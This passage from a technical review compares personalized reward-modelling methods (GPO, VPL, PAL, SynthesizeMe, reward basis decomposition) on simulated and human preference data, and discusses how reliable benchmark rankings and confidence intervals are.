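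The results also varied between users. In PersonalLLM, one of the eight simulated users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The single reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate model succeeded. Personalized reward modelling captured them only partly, despite its better average.

Dong and colleagues tested methods on new users, with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each. Group preference optimization (GPO), which trains a transformer to predict choices from embeddings of a user's earlier comparisons, did almost as well as models trained on all of a user's data. Using the reward model of the most similar known user was barely better than using one model for everyone. But GPO did poorly on the P-SOUPS dataset, and more training data didn't help. A method's rank on one simulated population therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank on another.

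### Results with human users

The gains mostly disappear when people supply the comparisons. Dong and colleagues found that all but one of the methods performed about equally well on TL;DR. The exception, which showed a language model a few of the user's earlier choices, did little better than guessing.

Ryan and colleagues tested methods on users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They also introduced SynthesizeMe, in which a language model proposes explanations for a user's choices, keeps those that help predict the user's other choices, and summarizes them as a written persona. The method then picks a few informative examples to go with the persona. The table gives accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B on test users.

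| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Single BTL reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same, with SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |

The single model beat all three earlier personalized methods by a wide margin. Adding personas made no clear difference, given 95% confidence intervals of more than ±5 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.7 points on PRISM.

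This comparison is unfair to the personalized methods in one respect. The single model was trained on all available comparisons, including those from users who gave too few answers for personalization, while the others were trained on a much smaller filtered set. The table therefore shows that a developer with a lot of pooled data and few comparisons per person may do better training one model on all of it, not that personalization itself hurts.

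Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language models disagreed about the better response, hoping to find questions of taste. This filter will also select pairs whose responses are about equally good. Users may choose inconsistently between such responses, which would limit how accurately any model could predict their choices.

SynthesizeMe helped when a language model judged responses without training on preference data. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, it improved on the best alternative by 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison from the user. Past choices were more useful than demographic details. But the personalized 70-billion-parameter judge reached 62.0% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 57.8% on PRISM, below a single BTL reward model with 3 billion parameters.

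Eldagla and colleagues provide the most direct null result. Their reward basis decomposition gives user u the weights

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u is the user's deviation from it. Setting every δ_u to zero turns the fitted model into a single reward model, so the change in accuracy measures what the user-specific part contributes. On Community Alignment, the change was less than 0.1 percentage points. Removing the penalty on δ_u made no difference, and neither did looking only at users with more than 200 comparisons.

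They then tried adapting to 60 users who were not in the training data.

| Comparisons from the new user | Shared weights only | Adapted to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adaptation never helped, and with few comparisons it seems to have fitted noise.

To check whether the method was too weak to find real differences, the researchers altered the PRISM embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along a chosen direction. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the data were sufficient to detect a difference of this size. But the planted difference was very large. Real differences may be subtler, or may not be linear in the embeddings of the one reward model used, and the researchers say they can't rule out either possibility.

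Some studies do report positive results on PRISM. Lee and colleagues found a gain of 1.4 points for new users. Shenfeld and colleagues report that with fewer than ten answers, their method improved AUC-ROC by 10–15% over a single reward model on PRISM and a second dataset, and that it needed 25 times less data than separate models for each user. AUC-ROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Both groups tested their own methods, and researchers prepare PRISM in different ways, so a shared test with the controls above would be more convincing than another comparison of published numbers.

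We also don't know how close 67% accuracy is to the highest achievable, because these tests did not measure how often the same person would repeat a choice.

### Do better predictions lead to better responses?

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy on a benchmark predicts the quality of the trained policy. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators scored the first kind above 4.8 out of 5 on the user's criteria and the second kind below 1.5.

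Existing reward models picked the right response up to 76% of the time without seeing any information about the user. Part of the explanation may be general quality. The annotators scored the preferred responses at about 4.9 for helpfulness and the others at 4.3 to 4.6. The best score also belonged to Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the responses. Methods designed for personalization were not consistently better than a single BTL model trained on the same data:

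| Method | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single BTL reward model | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

Each user in Ma and colleagues' test has only one question, so they had to adapt the personalized methods, and the test doesn't measure how well those methods learn from a user's comparisons. Adding a user's history directly to a reward model's input lowered accuracy. Performance recovered when a separate model first used the history to predict what the user wanted from the answer.

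Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to select or train responses, and had another language model score the results against the users' criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for selecting the best of 16 responses and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Older personalized benchmarks had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. They point out that they measured each model's accuracy precisely, on about a thousand pairs per domain, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only six models.

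*UXBench Pro* (2026) finds that the apparent value of personalization depends on whose responses are being judged and whether the judge knows the user. In its test of user profiles, the users did not judge the responses themselves. The pooled preference for personalization was 45.2%, where 50% means no preference. Users who rarely respond or write little made up 65.6% of the population and lowered the average. Giving each group equal weight raised the preference to 49.9%, which is no evidence of a benefit. Among people who seldom use AI, the preference was 37.3%. Personalization was most useful when the right response depended on the user and it was not yet clear from the conversation what she wanted.

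Personalization can also damage a model's other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that judged safety and reasoning well and trained it further on individual users. On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, it became better at predicting the user, but its scores on safety and reasoning benchmarks fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, where there was little to learn about individuals, its user predictions and benchmark scores stayed about the same. A test that measures only how well the model predicts its user would not detect this decline.

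### How certain are the rankings?

A confidence interval can be narrow even when the model is wrong. In the earlier 70/30 population, the average reward gap is −0.2, but the estimate from a single BTL model converges to 0.10. With 100,000 anonymous comparisons, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.12, which correctly describes the uncertainty about the pooled fit but excludes the true average.

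Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive intervals that allow for differences between users. In their model, each item has a few hidden features, and each user has a different smooth function that turns these features into a score. The functions need not be linear, but because they are smooth, a few underlying dimensions can closely approximate the table of all users' scores, much as in LoRe. Users compare random pairs of items, and their choices follow the BTL formula.

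The estimation has three steps.

1. **Fit the probabilities.** Least squares fits a table of choice probabilities, with a penalty that favours few dimensions. Fan and colleagues penalize the probabilities instead of the scores because this lets them bound the error of every single entry. Earlier results bounded only the overall error, which can be small even if the scores for a few users are badly wrong.
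2. **Remove the bias.** A penalty pulls estimates away from the values that fit best, so an interval around them would have the wrong centre. One step of Newton's method on the log-likelihood corrects for this.
3. **Refine individual scores.** For a single user's preferences, they also project the corrected table back onto a few dimensions, so that other users' answers reduce the noise.

Fan and colleagues obtain intervals for both the aggregate ranking and each user's own ranking. Intervals for the gaps between scores can be turned into an interval for a rank. Suppose we compare response A with four others. If the intervals put A clearly above B and C and clearly below D, but the gap between A and E could be anything from −0.2 to 0.5, then A ranks second or third. All four intervals have to be correct at once, so one simple way to achieve 95% confidence in the rank is to use 98.75% intervals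 for the gaps.

Like net-win clustering, the method needs panel data and a fixed list of items, so it suits ranking chatbots or conference papers better than it suits typical RLHF data. Fan and colleagues suggest both uses and test the method on data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The theory also assumes that users judge pairs at broadly similar rates, but on public websites a few users are very active and many answer only once.

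Some people are easier to predict than others, so when a user-specific reward model is tested, comparisons from the same user are not independent. Suppose a model predicts 67% of 9,010 held-out choices by 200 users correctly, as in the Community Alignment test. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points if we treat every choice as independent, but about 0.75 if users' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. Resampling whole users instead of single comparisons gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. The margins that Eldagla and colleagues report for Community Alignment reflect variation between training runs, but not the uncertainty from having chosen these 200 people.
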